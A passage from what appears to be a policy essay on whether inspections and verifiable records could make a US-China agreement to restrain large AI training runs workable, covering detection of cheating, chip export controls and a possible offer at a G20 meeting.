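A good enough chance of detection and response can make cheating unprofitable, so a rival's wish to cheat does not by itself rule out an agreement. The objection that rivals will cheat succeeds only if inspectors would miss the cheating or nobody would respond to it. Engineers have made enough progress on checking declared work that it is too strong to call detection impossible, though hidden sites remain a serious problem. The Versailles example concerns the lack of a response, and it is Dodge and Hochberg's best evidence because the other powers already knew what Germany was doing.

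The case for verification is that it would give governments more deals to consider. The United States could make its own restraint depend on what its monitors found rather than on China's word. Satellites made this possible for missile launchers between 1964 and 1972, although parity and cost also helped. A government as unsure about pausing as Vance was in 2025 could wait to decide until it knew what its inspectors could see. Research on verification costs little compared with the race and commits nobody to a treaty.

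This is somewhat urgent because export controls and verification depend on the same narrow supply chain. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy while it built up its own industry. Asia Times reported a Chinese consensus that tighter controls would only encourage self-sufficiency. If China becomes more self-sufficient, a rising share of the world's chips will come from factories that Western governments can neither shut off nor count without China's help. An agreement reached after that would need much more Chinese cooperation than one reached now.

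### Which disagreements records could settle

| Question in dispute | What better records could do |
|---|---|
| Has China paused too? | Settle much of it, apart from hidden sites |
| Are companies keeping their safety commitments? | Settle much of it, if redactions stay narrow |
| Did Chinese companies train on American models' answers? | Settle much of it, if both sides opened their files |
| Is such training wrong? | Nothing, because there is no agreed rule |
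| Does perplexity track danger? | Little, because this needs research |
| Should the United States keep its lead? | Nothing, because the interests conflict |
| Would anyone respond to a breach? | Little, because this depends on political will |

Verifiable records matter most to a government that wants mutual restraint but fears betrayal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two governments independently has an even chance of being in this position. Both would be in it only one time in four, so even perfect verification could produce mutual restraint at most that often, unless the threat of a response changed what the other governments wanted. A lack of verification can therefore be a real obstacle for one government even when what prevents a deal is that the other doesn't want restraint.

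An offer would reveal more than further speeches. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If either proposed a limit on large training runs and agreed to admit inspectors on the same terms, the other's reply would be some evidence of what he wanted. A refusal would still be ambiguous, as Iraq's obstruction was, but a counter-offer with narrower inspections would suggest that the two had begun to argue about verification.
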